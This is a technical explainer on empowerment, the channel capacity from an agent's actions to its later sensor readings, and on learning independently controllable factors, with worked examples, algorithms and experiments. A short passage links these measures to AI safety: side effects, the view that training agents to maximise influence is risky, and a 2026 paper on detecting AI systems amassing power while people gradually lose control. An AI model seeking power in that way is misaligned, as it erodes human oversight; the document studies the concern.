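# Empowerment and causal disentangling: measuring what an agent could influence

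## What it means to measure potential influence

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent could change what it will later sense. Causal disentangling is a way to find which features of the world an agent can change one at a time. An agent here is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a program. Both concern potential influence, meaning the differences an agent could make through the actions open to it, whether or not it takes them. Empowerment came out of research on adaptive behaviour in animals and robots, and causal disentangling came out of machine learning. AI safety researchers later took an interest in both.

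### Having a key and using it

Suppose a woman carries the key to a storeroom for thirty years and never opens the door. She has exercised no influence on the door, but she has had potential influence over it, because she could have opened it on any day. A colleague without a key could not have. Nobody could tell the two apart by watching what they did, because the difference is in what would have happened if they had tried to open the door.

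Fragility is a familiar property of this kind, since a glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives fragility as an example of what philosophers call a disposition. *Empowerment*, a survey of the field by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), begins with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and the survey attributes this to the value of being prepared.

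A measure of potential influence does not depend on what the agent actually does. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) suggest imagining the agent's body without its controller, as an "empty shell", and working out what that body could bring about from where it is.

### The perception-action loop

Suppose a small robot is in a room with a lamp and a door. The *state* is everything about the room and the robot that affects what happens next, such as whether the lamp is on, whether the door is open and where the robot is. The *sensor*, here a camera, gives a reading that depends on the state and usually shows only part of it. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to pick an action from the reading. The rule can involve chance, as in "when the room is dark, press the switch with probability 0.3". The *action* and the current state together determine the next state,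 or at least the probabilities of the possible next states. The new state produces a new reading, and the cycle, called the perception-action loop, repeats. Salge and colleagues draw the loop as a network with one set of variables for each time step and an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly. They add a memory for agents that retain something from earlier readings.

The choice of sensor matters because it determines which outcomes count as different. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same result if only the visible page counts, but different results if the feel of the moving hand counts too. They chose to count whatever differences the agent itself perceives. Later authors often count differences in the state instead, which gives the same answer when the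 sensor shows the whole state.

### Counting influence in bits

A measure of potential influence should capture how clearly an agent's choice of action shows up in the outcome. Counting the actions open to the agent would be simpler, but Klyubin and colleagues saw two faults in this: several actions may lead to the same result, and one action may lead to different results on different occasions. An agent with a hundred actions has no control if they all end in the same reading.

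Information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948 to study communication, provides the right tool for measuring potential influence. A sender transmits a signal, and a receiver gets a signal that may differ from it. The *channel* between them is a table that gives the probability of each received signal for each signal sent. To apply this to an agent, we treat the action as the signal sent and the later reading as the signal received.

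*Entropy* is the uncertainty about a quantity X before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that X takes the value x, and the sum runs over all values of X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. An event that happens one time in ten has an entropy of 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47 bits, usually written H(0.1).

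The *conditional entropy* H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once one knows X. *Mutual information* is the part that has gone:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

It is how many bits knowing one variable tells you, on average, about the other. Its value depends on the channel and also on how often the sender uses each signal. *Channel capacity* is the largest value it can reach over all ways of choosing the input:

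C = max I(X;Y), over all distributions p(x)

Capacity is therefore a property of the channel alone, whatever the sender's habits.

For example, a robot might control a lamp with a faulty switch. Up should turn the lamp on and down should turn it off, but one time in ten the lamp ends in the wrong state. Knowing the switch's position therefore leaves H(0.1), or about 0.47 bits, of uncertainty about the lamp, whichever position it is. Without knowing the position, the uncertainty is at most 1 bit, which it reaches when the robot sets the switch up half the time. So the capacity is 1 − H(0.1), or about 0.53 bits.

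If the robot instead sets the switch up nine times in ten, choosing at random, the mutual information is only about 0.21 bits. If it always leaves the switch down, the mutual information is 0. The capacity is 0.53 bits in all these cases. Mutual information under the robot's own habits is one way to measure exercised influence, and capacity measures potential influence. By this measure, the woman with the storeroom key has 1 bit of potential influence over whether the door is open or shut, and she has exercised none of it.

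Disconnecting the wire makes the lamp's state independent of the switch, so H(Y|X) equals H(Y), and the mutual information is 0 however the switch is used. The capacity is therefore 0 bits, even if the lamp flickers at random and has high entropy, because none of the flicker comes from the switch. But a switch that always gives the wrong result has a capacity of 1 bit, because anyone who knows the wires are crossed can still put the lamp in either state.

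### Why the action must come from outside the loop

Suppose the robot's policy is to sound a chime whenever it sees daylight at the window. The chime and the daylight are then perfectly correlated, and if it is light half the time, they share 1 bit of mutual information, even though the robot has no influence over the sun. The correlation arises because the daylight affects the robot's sensor reading, the policy turns that reading into an action, and the daylight continues into the next moment regardless of the action.

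Taking the maximum over inputs does not fix this problem. Someone who filled in the channel's table with observed frequencies (daylight always follows a chime, darkness always follows silence) would calculate a capacity of 1 bit. The table has to hold the results of *interventions* in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's sense, where somebody sets the action regardless of what the sensor shows and then observes what follows. Salge and colleagues write this as p(y|x̂), where the hat marks a value that someone has set, not just observed. If a coin toss decides when the chime sounds, the daylight goes on as before, so the capacity is 0.

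In *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, Ay and Polani (2006) compare the procedure to putting dye in a river. The river must not already contain the dye, so that any trace downstream must have come from where someone poured it in. Choosing an action at random, independently of everything else in the system, likewise ensures that any later trace of the choice came from the action.

One worked example has four variables, each 0 or 1. A fair coin toss sets W. X and Y both copy W. Z is 1 if X and Y differ and 0 if they agree. X and Y share 1 bit of mutual information, but setting X by hand does nothing to Y, so the flow of influence from X to Y is 0 bits. An observer can also miss influence. Z is always 0 because X and Y always agree, so an observer would conclude that nothing affects it. Holding Y at 0 by hand makes Z a copy of X, and therefore of W, so the flow of influence from W to Z is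 then 1 bit.

An experimenter does not always have to carry out the intervention. Salge and colleagues note that ordinary records of actions and readings are enough if one can rule out a common cause of both and any influence of the readings on the actions. Klyubin and colleagues can work out the effect of an action from observations alone in a simulation, where the experimenter sees the whole state at every step. Ruling out common causes is much harder for a robot in a real room.

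### Features and factors of variation

A number of bits measures how much an agent can influence, but doesn't identify what it can influence. In the room with the lamp and the door, a person would name both. The robot's camera delivers perhaps ten thousand pixel values, and none of them is "the lamp" or "the door". Switching on the lamp brightens nearly all the pixels. Opening the door changes the pixels where the door was, and its shadow changes others.

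The brightness of the lamp and the angle of the door are *factors of variation*, underlying quantities whose changes explain the changes in the observations. The review article *Representation Learning* (2012) gives a similar example, in which light sources, the shapes of objects and the materials of their surfaces interact to produce an image, and shadows can create the illusion of edges.

An *encoder* is a learned function that turns the ten thousand pixel values into a short list of numbers, the *features*. Ideally, one feature would track the lamp and another the door. A common way to train an encoder is to pair it with a second function that rebuilds the image from the features, and adjust both until the rebuilt image is close to the original. The pair is called an *autoencoder*.

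Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017) point out in *Independently Controllable Features* that features can be good enough to rebuild an image without being sensible, because any reversible scrambling of them would allow the image to be rebuilt just as well. For example, a lamp can be coded as 1 when lit and 0 when dark, and a door as 1 when open and 0 when shut. One encoder might output these two values, while another might output their sum and difference, giving 1 and 1 when the lamp is lit and the door is shut, and 2 and 0 when the lamp is lit and the door is open. Both outputs fully describe the lamp and the door, so rebuilding alone gives no reason to prefer either.

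The robot's actions can give a reason to prefer the list of lamp and door over the list of sums and differences. When the robot presses the switch, only one number changes in the first list, while both change in the second. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for independently controllable factors, those that some policy can change while leaving the others nearly unchanged. They train the encoder and the policies together, using a score called *selectivity* that measures the extent to which a policy changes only its own feature.

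### How much, and which things

Research on potential influence has addressed two questions: how much an agent could influence, expressed as a number of bits, and which things it could influence, expressed as a list of factors.

The amount of potential influence an agent has can change without changing the list of things it can influence, and the list can change without changing the amount. Suppose one robot can reliably turn a lamp on or off and open or shut a door. It can bring about four outcomes, which is 2 bits. A second robot cannot open its door but can reliably set its lamp to four levels of brightness. It also has 2 bits of potential influence, but only the lamp is on its list. If the first robot's lamp has the faulty switch from before, its potential influence drops to about 1.53 bits, but its list still includes both the lamp and the door.

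In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire proposed measuring an agent's potential influence as the capacity of the channel from its actions to its later sensor readings. Their paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, called this capacity empowerment. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd had earlier analysed control over a single time step in terms of Shannon information. The Hertfordshire group wanted a utility function, a score for which situations to prefer, that would work without redesign for each new animal, robot or task. One example they drew on was the board game Othello, where having more moves available is a good sign whatever the player plans to do with them.

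The question of which things an agent can influence was applied to learned features later. Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and their co-authors put it forward in this form in March 2017. A fuller version followed that August in *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), and another from Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018) in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*. Researchers are still developing new methods for the problem. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris work on it in *From Pixels to Factors* because learning algorithms need far less experience when they are given the separate factors, but a person usually has to supply them.

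Safety researchers took up these measures because of side effects, the damage a machine might do while pursuing its goal. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) preferred that a cleaning robot keep its water bucket out of any room where a spill could ruin the electronics, even if the robot had no plan to pour any out. As with the key, their concern was potential influence. They discussed training an agent to keep its empowerment low, but saw difficulties with the idea. Most researchers who used the measure were training agents to raise it.

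*Learning Impact in RL*, an online forum post, looks for a way to have a machine learn what counts as an impact. It links empowerment with the "causal disentangling" that Yoshua Bengio described in a talk at Asilomar, and says that training an agent to maximise its influence "seems like a bad idea".

More recently, the concern has extended to people's influence. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, argue that we need a way to measure power to recognise when an AI system is amassing it. They also want to measure the power of the people around such systems, who could lose control through many small transfers, each unremarkable at the time.

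## Empowerment as the capacity of an agent's action channel

### A utility function that needs no redesign

Klyubin and colleagues looked to animals for a utility function that nobody would have to rewrite for each new body and task. Animals keep quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar within safe limits, which guides them toward helpful actions. This mechanism works for every species, but the list of quantities had to evolve separately in different groups. The researchers conjectured that a single utility function could help individuals of any species survive. It would have to be local, meaning that an animal could use it without a long record of the past or knowledge of the whole world.

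Their candidate came from noticing that in many good situations, an agent is better off because of what it could do, whatever it ends up doing. A predator with better senses and muscles hunts better, a high-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates, and a person with money can take up more activities. Their advice for an agent without a definite plan was "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

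Natural selection gives too little feedback to fit an animal's behaviour to every situation it might meet, so a general preference for control could be useful in situations its ancestors never faced. Salge and colleagues therefore hypothesised that animals without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment. They also hypothesised that evolution tends to raise the empowerment of organisms, and that maximising empowerment helps artificial agents with many different tasks. They regarded the evidence for all three hypotheses as inconclusive. Living things also need energy to exert influence, and Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, note that empowerment and similar measures do not explicitly account for this energy use.

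### The n-step definition

Empowerment applies channel capacity to a sequence of actions. For an agent that starts in state s and has a horizon of n steps, it is:

Eₙ(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), over all distributions p(a)

A is a whole sequence of n actions, treated as one signal, so an agent with 5 actions has 5ⁿ signals to choose from. S′ is the sensor reading just after the last action. The symbol s after the bar means that the starting state stays fixed throughout the calculation. p(a) is the probability of choosing the sequence a, and the maximum runs over every way of assigning these probabilities. Written out, the mutual information is:

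I(A; S′ | s) = Σ p(a) p(s′|a,s) log₂ [p(s′|a,s) / p(s′|s)]

The sum covers every sequence a and every reading s′. The agent's body and surroundings determine p(s′|a,s), the probability of each reading after each sequence. The probability p(s′|s) is the average of p(s′|a,s) over all sequences, weighted by p(a). The ratio is large when a sequence makes a reading much more likely than it is on average. If every sequence has the same effect, all the ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the agent has no empowerment.

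Only the last reading counts, so if the agent switches a lamp on at the first step and off at the second, the lamp's brief change adds nothing to empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues used only the last reading for simplicity, although the traces of an action could be spread over several readings.

Empowerment also depends on whether the agent knows its starting state. Suppose the lamp switch is wired in reverse in half of all rooms. An agent that knows which kind of room it is in can turn the lamp on or off at will, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If it cannot tell the rooms apart, the lamp comes on half the time however it sets the switch, so its empowerment is 0 bits. Salge and colleagues report that, in general, average empowerment is never lower for an agent that can tell all the states apart than for one that cannot, and that an agent with partial knowledge falls between the two.

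### Counting outcomes on a grid

The formula becomes much simpler in a deterministic world, where each sequence always leads to the same reading. Knowing the sequence then leaves no uncertainty about the reading, so H(S′|A) is 0 and the mutual information is just H(S′). Entropy is highest when all the possible readings are equally likely. The agent can make them so by picking one sequence for each reading it can reach and choosing among those sequences with equal probability. If it can reach N distinguishable readings, then:

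Eₙ(s) = log₂ N

Suppose a robot on a large square grid can move one cell up, down, left or right, or stay put. Its sensor shows which cell it is in, and moving into a wall leaves it where it was. Away from the walls it can reach 5 cells in one step, but in a corner it can reach only 3, its own cell and two neighbours.

The robot has 25 possible two-step sequences, but many of them end in the same cell. Moving left and then right, for example, has the same result as staying put twice. Klyubin and colleagues give the number of cells reachable in n steps in the open as 2n² + 2n + 1, which is 13 for two steps. In the corner, the robot can reach 6.

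| Horizon | In the open | In a corner |
|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 3 cells, 1.58 bits |
| n = 2 | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |

### Why the definition takes a maximum

Giving every sequence the same probability and calculating the mutual information once would be easier, but on the open grid with two steps, this gives about 3.54 bits instead of 3.70 because the outcomes are not equally likely. Five of the 25 sequences return the robot to its starting cell, while only one reaches each of the four farthest cells.

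The difference can be much larger. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, imagine an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If all actions are equally likely, the agent nearly always ends in the first state, and the mutual information is only a little over 0.05 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). That is close to the value of 0 for an agent whose actions all do the same thing, even though this agent can choose between two outcomes with certainty. The capacity is about 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, because mutual information is highest when the agent takes the unusual action half the time.

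Duplicate actions become more of a problem as the horizon grows. Jung and colleagues give the example of a world with three states and two actions, in which the agent cannot leave the third state. In the second state, the two actions have different results, so the agent has two distinct options, but most of the 32 possible sequences of five actions end in the third state. If all sequences are equally likely, the effective number of options falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five, whereas it stays at 2 under the maximising distribution.

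### Computing the capacity

In a noisy world, counting outcomes is not enough, and somebody has to find the best distribution. Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto separately published a method for this in 1972. Given the table of probabilities p(s′|a,s), the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm goes as follows:

1. Give every sequence of actions the same probability.
2. Average the sequences' outcome probabilities, using the current weights, to get p(s′|s).
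3. Score each sequence by how far its outcomes differ from that average: d(a) = Σ p(s′|a,s) ln [p(s′|a,s) / p(s′|s)].
4. Multiply the probability of each sequence by e raised to its score, then divide them all by their total so that they again add up to 1.
5. Return to step 2. At each round, the average score, weighted by the current probabilities, is the estimate of capacity in nats. Stop when it barely changes.

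For example, a robot might have a button that turns on a lamp half the time, while waiting always leaves the lamp off. If the robot waits and presses with equal probability, the lamp is on a quarter of the time. Waiting then scores 0.29 nats and pressing scores 0.14, because pressing also leaves the lamp off half the time. The probability of pressing therefore drops from 50% to 46% in the first round and 44% in the second, and settles at 40%. Both actions then score 0.22 nats, so the capacity is 0.22 nats, or 0.32 bits.

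One round is enough for Jung and colleagues' 100 actions. The unusual action starts with a probability of 1%, and step 4 raises that probability to 50% because the action's outcome is so rare. Salge and colleagues warn that no sequence may start with a probability of exactly 0, since multiplying can never raise it.

The main obstacle is the number of action sequences. With 5 actions and a horizon of 10, there are nearly 10 million, and each needs its own row in the table. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut by Tom Anthony and others, which keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most to empowerment and builds longer ones by continuing from where those end. Later researchers replaced the table with learned estimates.

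### From a score to a way of behaving

The distribution that attains capacity is used to calculate a state's score, not to describe what the agent does there. In the corner of the grid, that distribution gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third, but a robot that wanted high empowerment would leave the corner instead of picking its moves this way.

The usual empowerment-maximising agent is greedy. For each action, it works out which states might follow and calculates the empowerment of each. It then takes the action with the highest average empowerment, weighted by how likely each state is, and repeats the process from the new state. With a horizon of one step, the robot in the corner would compare 1.58 bits for staying with 2 bits for either neighbouring cell, from which it could reach four cells. It would move along the wall and then away from it, to a cell with 2.32 bits.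 From there it would have no reason to prefer one open cell to another.

Such an agent can get stuck in a state that is better than its neighbours but worse than others farther away. Salge and colleagues also point out that it has no particular drive to explore, so if its empowerment is already high, it can go on knowing little about the rest of the world. They therefore see empowerment as complementing curiosity-based methods, which reward an agent for learning.

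### Boxes, mazes and evolved sensors

Klyubin and colleagues first tested whether empowerment could be used to identify sensible places without anyone coding them in. They put a box on an infinite grid and calculated the agent's empowerment over five steps from each cell. Without the box, the agent could reach 61 cells from any starting cell, so its empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere.

An immovable box blocked the agent's path, so empowerment fell to as low as 5.86 bits near it. When the agent could push the box and see where it was, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits nearby, because the agent could end up in the same place with the box in different places. When the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. The formula was the same in each case, and only the box's behaviour and the agent's sensor changed.

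They then built a maze of 100 cells and tried horizons of 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps. With five steps, empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits in the most enclosed cell, which could reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the best connected, which could reach 46. Cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all the other cells. This is partly true by definition, since empowerment in a deterministic maze depends only on the number of cells reachable within n steps. The relationship is still useful because it lets an agent estimate how central its position is without a map of the whole maze.

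Anthony and his co-authors later found a similar relationship in a box-pushing world and in random networks. The relationship did not hold when the box was beyond the agent's horizon. A horizon can also be too long. In the maze, an agent with enough steps can reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so every cell has the same empowerment, about 6.64 bits, and a greedy agent has no basis for choosing between moves.

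The group also used simulated evolution to choose an agent's sensors. The agent lived on a grid where the concentration of a chemical fell with distance from the centre. The process favoured sensor arrangements that gave high four-step empowerment, with a small penalty for each extra sensor. Near the centre, it produced clusters of sensors that roughly located the centre, while far away it produced sensors that registered only the centre's direction. When the researchers evolved the agent's means of acting instead, many different designs did equally well.

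### Balancing without a goal

Moving from grids to physical systems can make empowerment infinite. If an agent can choose any real number as its action and its sensor reads the result exactly, it can store unlimited information in the digits. Jung and colleagues limited their agents to a few actions, but in a noise-free simulation, each action sequence usually ended in a slightly different state, so empowerment was at its maximum everywhere. They added random noise to the outcomes so that nearly identical outcomes counted as partly the same.

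The first test was a pole hanging from a motor that was too weak to lift it in one swing. The agent had five levels of force and calculated empowerment over three steps, using a known model of the physics. Although nobody had given it this goal, it swung the pole back and forth, raised it upright and kept it balanced until the 20-second run ended. Its movements were close to those of a controller that the researchers had optimised to raise the pole as fast as possible.

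Near the top, small forces can send the pole in very different directions, but a weak motor can do little with a pole that hangs straight down. Salge and colleagues noticed that the pole's momentum also helps. The agent cannot hold a moving pole still, so it sometimes has to pass through states of lower empowerment, which makes it get stuck less easily than it might in a maze.

Jung and colleagues also simulated a bicycle that would fall over without constant correction. A fallen bicycle has zero empowerment, because no action affects it. They started the bicycle at leans of up to 10 degrees, with the lean changing by up to 30 degrees a second in either direction. The agent kept it up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting conditions, and in many of the other cases no rider could have saved it.

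The hardest test was a two-part gymnast on a high bar who could apply force only at the hips. With a horizon of five steps, the agent swung the gymnast up into a handstand and held it there. The researchers had given the agent a special balancing action designed for the handstand position, but it still had to find the handstand and choose the action at the right time.

In another experiment, the agent began without a model of the pole and had to learn one. The researchers compared it with RMAX, a standard learning algorithm that explores unfamiliar states and then maximises a reward, here for bringing the pole upright quickly. The empowerment agent settled into its final behaviour after 3 episodes of 500 steps, while RMAX took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided up the possible states. RMAX eventually did somewhat better at bringing the pole upright quickly. Part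 of the difference in learning speed came from the empowerment agent's smoother model, which could generalise from a few examples, while RMAX had to visit each part of its grid.

These tasks all suited empowerment because the aim in each was to avoid states in which the agent could do little. Jung and colleagues call them survival-type scenarios, and acknowledge that an empowerment-maximising agent would not hold the pole at an arbitrary slant if that were the goal. They also had to set the horizon, the noise and the length of each step by trial and error for every task. Salge and colleagues found that in some settings, a pendulum with a more powerful motor stayed hanging down. With enough force, the agent could get almost anywhere from the bottom, so it had no need to swing up.

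### Acting with feedback

All the calculations so far have been open-loop, meaning the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions at the start. A closed-loop agent can use the result of each step to choose its next action.

Feedback can increase an agent's control, as the lamp with possibly crossed wires shows. Suppose an indicator reveals after the first step whether the wires are crossed, and the agent sets the switch at the second step. If the agent has to choose the switch position in advance, it has no control over the lamp's final state, and its empowerment by the 2005 formula is 0 bits. If it can look at the indicator first, it can choose whether the lamp ends up on or off, which gives it 1 bit of control.

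Mutual information is no longer a safe measure once the agent can respond to its readings, as with the robot that chimes at daylight. *Directed information*, which James Massey defined in 1990, counts only what flows forward from one sequence to the other. For n actions and n readings, with each action coming just before the reading of the same number, it is:

I(Aⁿ → Oⁿ) = Σ I(Aⁱ; Oᵢ | Oⁱ⁻¹), for i from 1 to n

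Here Aⁱ is the first i actions, Oᵢ is the i-th reading, and Oⁱ⁻¹ is all the readings before it. Each term measures how much an observer who already knows the earlier readings would learn about the new one from the actions so far.

Suppose the robot is silent at the first step, then sees either daylight or darkness, with equal probability. It chimes at the second step if it saw daylight, and its second reading is the same as the first. The chime adds no information about the second reading beyond what the first provides, so the directed information from the robot's actions to its readings is 0 bits. The first reading fully determines whether the robot chimes, so the directed information from readings to actions is 1 bit. The two add up to the 1 bit of mutual information between actions and readings. Massey and a co-author proved that this sum always holds, provided the information from readings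 to actions counts only the readings that came before each action.

Philippe Capdepuy defined closed-loop empowerment as the highest directed information from actions to readings that any permitted agent could achieve. Most researchers still use the open-loop form because it is much easier to calculate. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios, though they mention one of Capdepuy's examples, in which it raised empowerment.

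Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) state in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* that Capdepuy's measure becomes the 2005 measure when the agent is open-loop. This holds only if the last reading reveals as much about the actions as all the readings together. In the lamp example, the last reading reveals less. Someone who sees both the indicator and the lamp can work out how the agent set the switch, so even an open-loop agent can have 1 bit of directed information. The 2005 formula counts only the lamp and gives 0.

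### Plasticity and its trade-off with empowerment

Directed information can also measure how much an agent responds to the world. Abel and colleagues define *plasticity* as the directed information from an agent's readings to its actions. For several possible environments, they take the highest value. An agent that always does the same thing has zero plasticity, and so does one that follows a fixed schedule whatever it sees.

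An agent and its environment can be treated as two parties exchanging signals, each responding to what has gone before. Each party's plasticity is then the same quantity as the other's empowerment. For example, when Alice and Bob play poker, Bob observes Alice's bets, so her influence on his play is both her empowerment and his plasticity. With more chips, she can make more different bets, which gives him more scope to respond. If Bob ignored her bets completely, she would have no empowerment over him, whatever her strategy.

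Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent cannot have the highest possible empowerment and the highest possible plasticity over the same period. The information flowing from actions to readings and the information flowing from readings to actions add up to the total the two sequences share, which cannot exceed the entropy of either sequence. With two actions, two readings and ten steps, the sum is therefore at most 10 bits. If either empowerment or plasticity reaches that limit, the other is zero.

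The limit applies to the influence that a particular agent exercises through its policy, not to the potential influence that Klyubin and colleagues wanted to measure. It also applies only when both measures cover the same period, so an agent can alternate between responding and taking control. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, a write-up of a talk Abel gave in 2026, Hadi adds that an agent well below the limit can increase both measures at once.

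Hadi describes two small experiments from the talk, in which a learning program chose between two slot machines with unknown odds. When the program chose at random more often, its plasticity fell, reaching zero when every choice was random. When it began with more optimistic estimates of the machines, its empowerment rose, because it tried both instead of settling on one immediately.

In a deterministic world, this definition gives an agent zero plasticity even if it bases every move on what it sees. The agent's past actions determine every reading, so the readings contain nothing new for it to respond to. Abel and colleagues suggest that a version based on the agent's beliefs or memory would avoid this, since an agent that has forgotten its past actions can still learn from what it sees.

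Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, have begun to train agents to maximise plasticity. Their method rewards an agent at each step according to how much its choice of action depends on the state it has just reached, and also counts expected future rewards. They tested it in a world with two states and two actions. The agent's action determines where it goes next in only one of the states. The learned policy ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment.

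The zero refers to the influence the agent exercises under its policy. The agent always takes the same action in a given state, so once the states are known, its actions add no information about what comes next. It could still choose where to go from the first state, so by the 2005 definition it has 1 bit of empowerment there.

In a larger test, Lucas and Precup gave the agent a choice between two rooms. In one it could move freely, and in the other it had no control over where it went because every action moved it to a random cell. It chose the random room, where it always had something new to respond to.

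## Estimating empowerment when the world is too large to enumerate

### Why the exact calculation fails

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm needs a table that grows with the number of states and the number of action sequences. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, calculate that with m actions, a horizon of n steps and S states, the work grows as mⁿ × S². For five actions, five steps and a 20-by-20 grid, that is 3,125 × 400², or 500 million operations, which a computer can manage. But if the agent sees the grid as a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels, and any image might occur, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

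The probabilities in the table are also often unknown. A robot in an unfamiliar building has a record of what it did and what happened next, but not the probability of each outcome. Jung and colleagues' agent first learned a model of its pole, which is feasible when the state is just an angle and a speed. Mohamed and Rezende wanted to avoid this step for images because accurate models of images were hard to learn.

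### A lower bound from guessing the actions

Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much the outcome reveals about the actions:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

The first term is easy to calculate because the agent sets the probabilities of its own actions. The second depends on p(a|s′,s), the probability that the agent took the sequence a, given where it started and ended. Calculating this probability requires knowing the dynamics.

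Mohamed and Rezende's solution, which they took from earlier work by Barber and Agakov, is to train a guesser. This is a neural network that looks at the start and the outcome and gives a probability q(a|s′,s) to each sequence. On average, no guesser can give the sequences that really occurred a higher log probability than the true probabilities do:

E[log₂ p(a|s′,s)] ≥ E[log₂ q(a|s′,s)]

The left side equals −H(A|S′,s), so putting q in place of p can only lower the result. This gives the *variational lower bound*:

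I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log₂ q(a | s′, s)]

The gap between the two sides is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between p and q, which measures how far the guesses are from the true probabilities and is zero only when they match. Bengio and colleagues use a selectivity score based on a similar bound to find separate factors.

The lamp with the faulty switch shows how the bound behaves. The robot sets the switch up half the time, so H(A) is 1 bit, and the lamp matches the switch nine times in ten. A guesser sees the lamp and says how likely it is that the switch matches:

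| Guesser's probability of a match | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 70% | 0.36 bits |
| 90% (the true value) | 0.53 bits |
| 99% | 0.32 bits |
| 99.99% | −0.33 bits |

Only the correct guesser reaches the true value of 0.53 bits. An overconfident one can produce a negative score, although mutual information is never negative. A low score alone therefore does not show whether the agent has little control or the guesser is bad.

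The bound is useful because it can be estimated from examples alone. The agent acts, records the result and checks how much probability the guesser gave to what the agent did. But the average over a limited number of examples can be too high by chance. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) notes that ruling this out with a high-confidence lower bound that holds for any distribution requires exponentially many samples.

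### Empowerment from images

Mohamed and Rezende turned the bound into a way of computing empowerment directly from images:

1. Let the agent act, and record the image at the start, the sequence of actions and the image at the end.
2. Train the guesser to predict the actions from the two images, one action after another.
3. Shift probability toward the sequences that the guesser identifies most reliably.
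4. Train another network to output the resulting score for any starting image, so that the agent can look up a state's empowerment without repeating the calculation.

For step 3, let u(a) be the average natural logarithm of the probability that the guesser gives to sequence a after the agent takes it. The best probability for a sequence is then proportional to e raised to the power u(a), and the logarithm of the sum of these terms over all sequences is the empowerment estimate in nats. (The researchers also include a setting that limits how random the actions may become.)

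In a deterministic world, the sum equals the number of cells the agent can reach, which matches the earlier rule of counting outcomes. If k sequences lead to the same cell, a perfect guesser gives each sequence a probability of 1/k, so together they add k × 1/k = 1 to the sum.

The researchers tested the method with a five-step horizon in rooms with at most 400 states, where they could also run Blahut-Arimoto. Both methods found the highest empowerment in the middle of a large room, at the centre of a cross-shaped room and near the doors between two rooms. In the two-room test, the estimates correlated almost perfectly with the exact values (1.00), although they differed somewhat in value (R² of 0.90). An agent that only compares neighbouring states can tolerate such errors as long as the estimates rank those states correctly.

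They then tried worlds too large for the exact method. When a locked door separated two rooms, empowerment was highest near the key until the agent picked it up, and near the door afterwards. In a maze filling with lava, the agent built a wall to block the flow. In a physics simulation, it learned to flee a predator that would have sent it to a random location. The behaviour was sensible in each case, but there were no exact values to check the empowerment estimates against.

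### Replacing action sequences with skills

Mohamed and Rezende's guesser has to name every action in a sequence fixed in advance. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra replaced the sequences with *skills* in *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016). A skill is a policy with a label z, so it can respond to what the agent sees along the way. The agent draws a label at random and follows that policy until it stops. A classifier then guesses the label from the starting and final states, and the bound keeps the same form:

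I(Z; S′ | s) ≥ H(Z) + E[log₂ q(z | s′, s)]

After each attempt, the agent receives the reward log₂ q(z|s′,s) − log₂ p(z), whose average is the right-hand side. The classifier learns to tell the skills apart, and the policies learn to end in places the classifier can distinguish.

Because the label is chosen at random, the agent can use feedback without the problem of the robot that chimes at daylight. In the case of the possibly crossed wires, it could learn one skill that turns the lamp on and another that turns it off, both of which check the indicator first. The reward can then reach the full 1 bit that the open-loop formula misses.

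Gregor and colleagues also tried a version without labels, in which the path the agent takes is the skill. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) shows that this version's reward is biased when the world is partly random, and that the bias can seriously reduce the empowerment the agent achieves.

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues developed another method in *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), usually shortened to DIAYN. Their classifier guesses the skill from every state along the way, not just the last. They wanted high mutual information between skills and states, varied actions overall, and no skills that differ only in their actions. A robot that presses a disconnected button under one skill and waits under another has made no difference to the world. Written as a formula, these three aims are:

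I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z)

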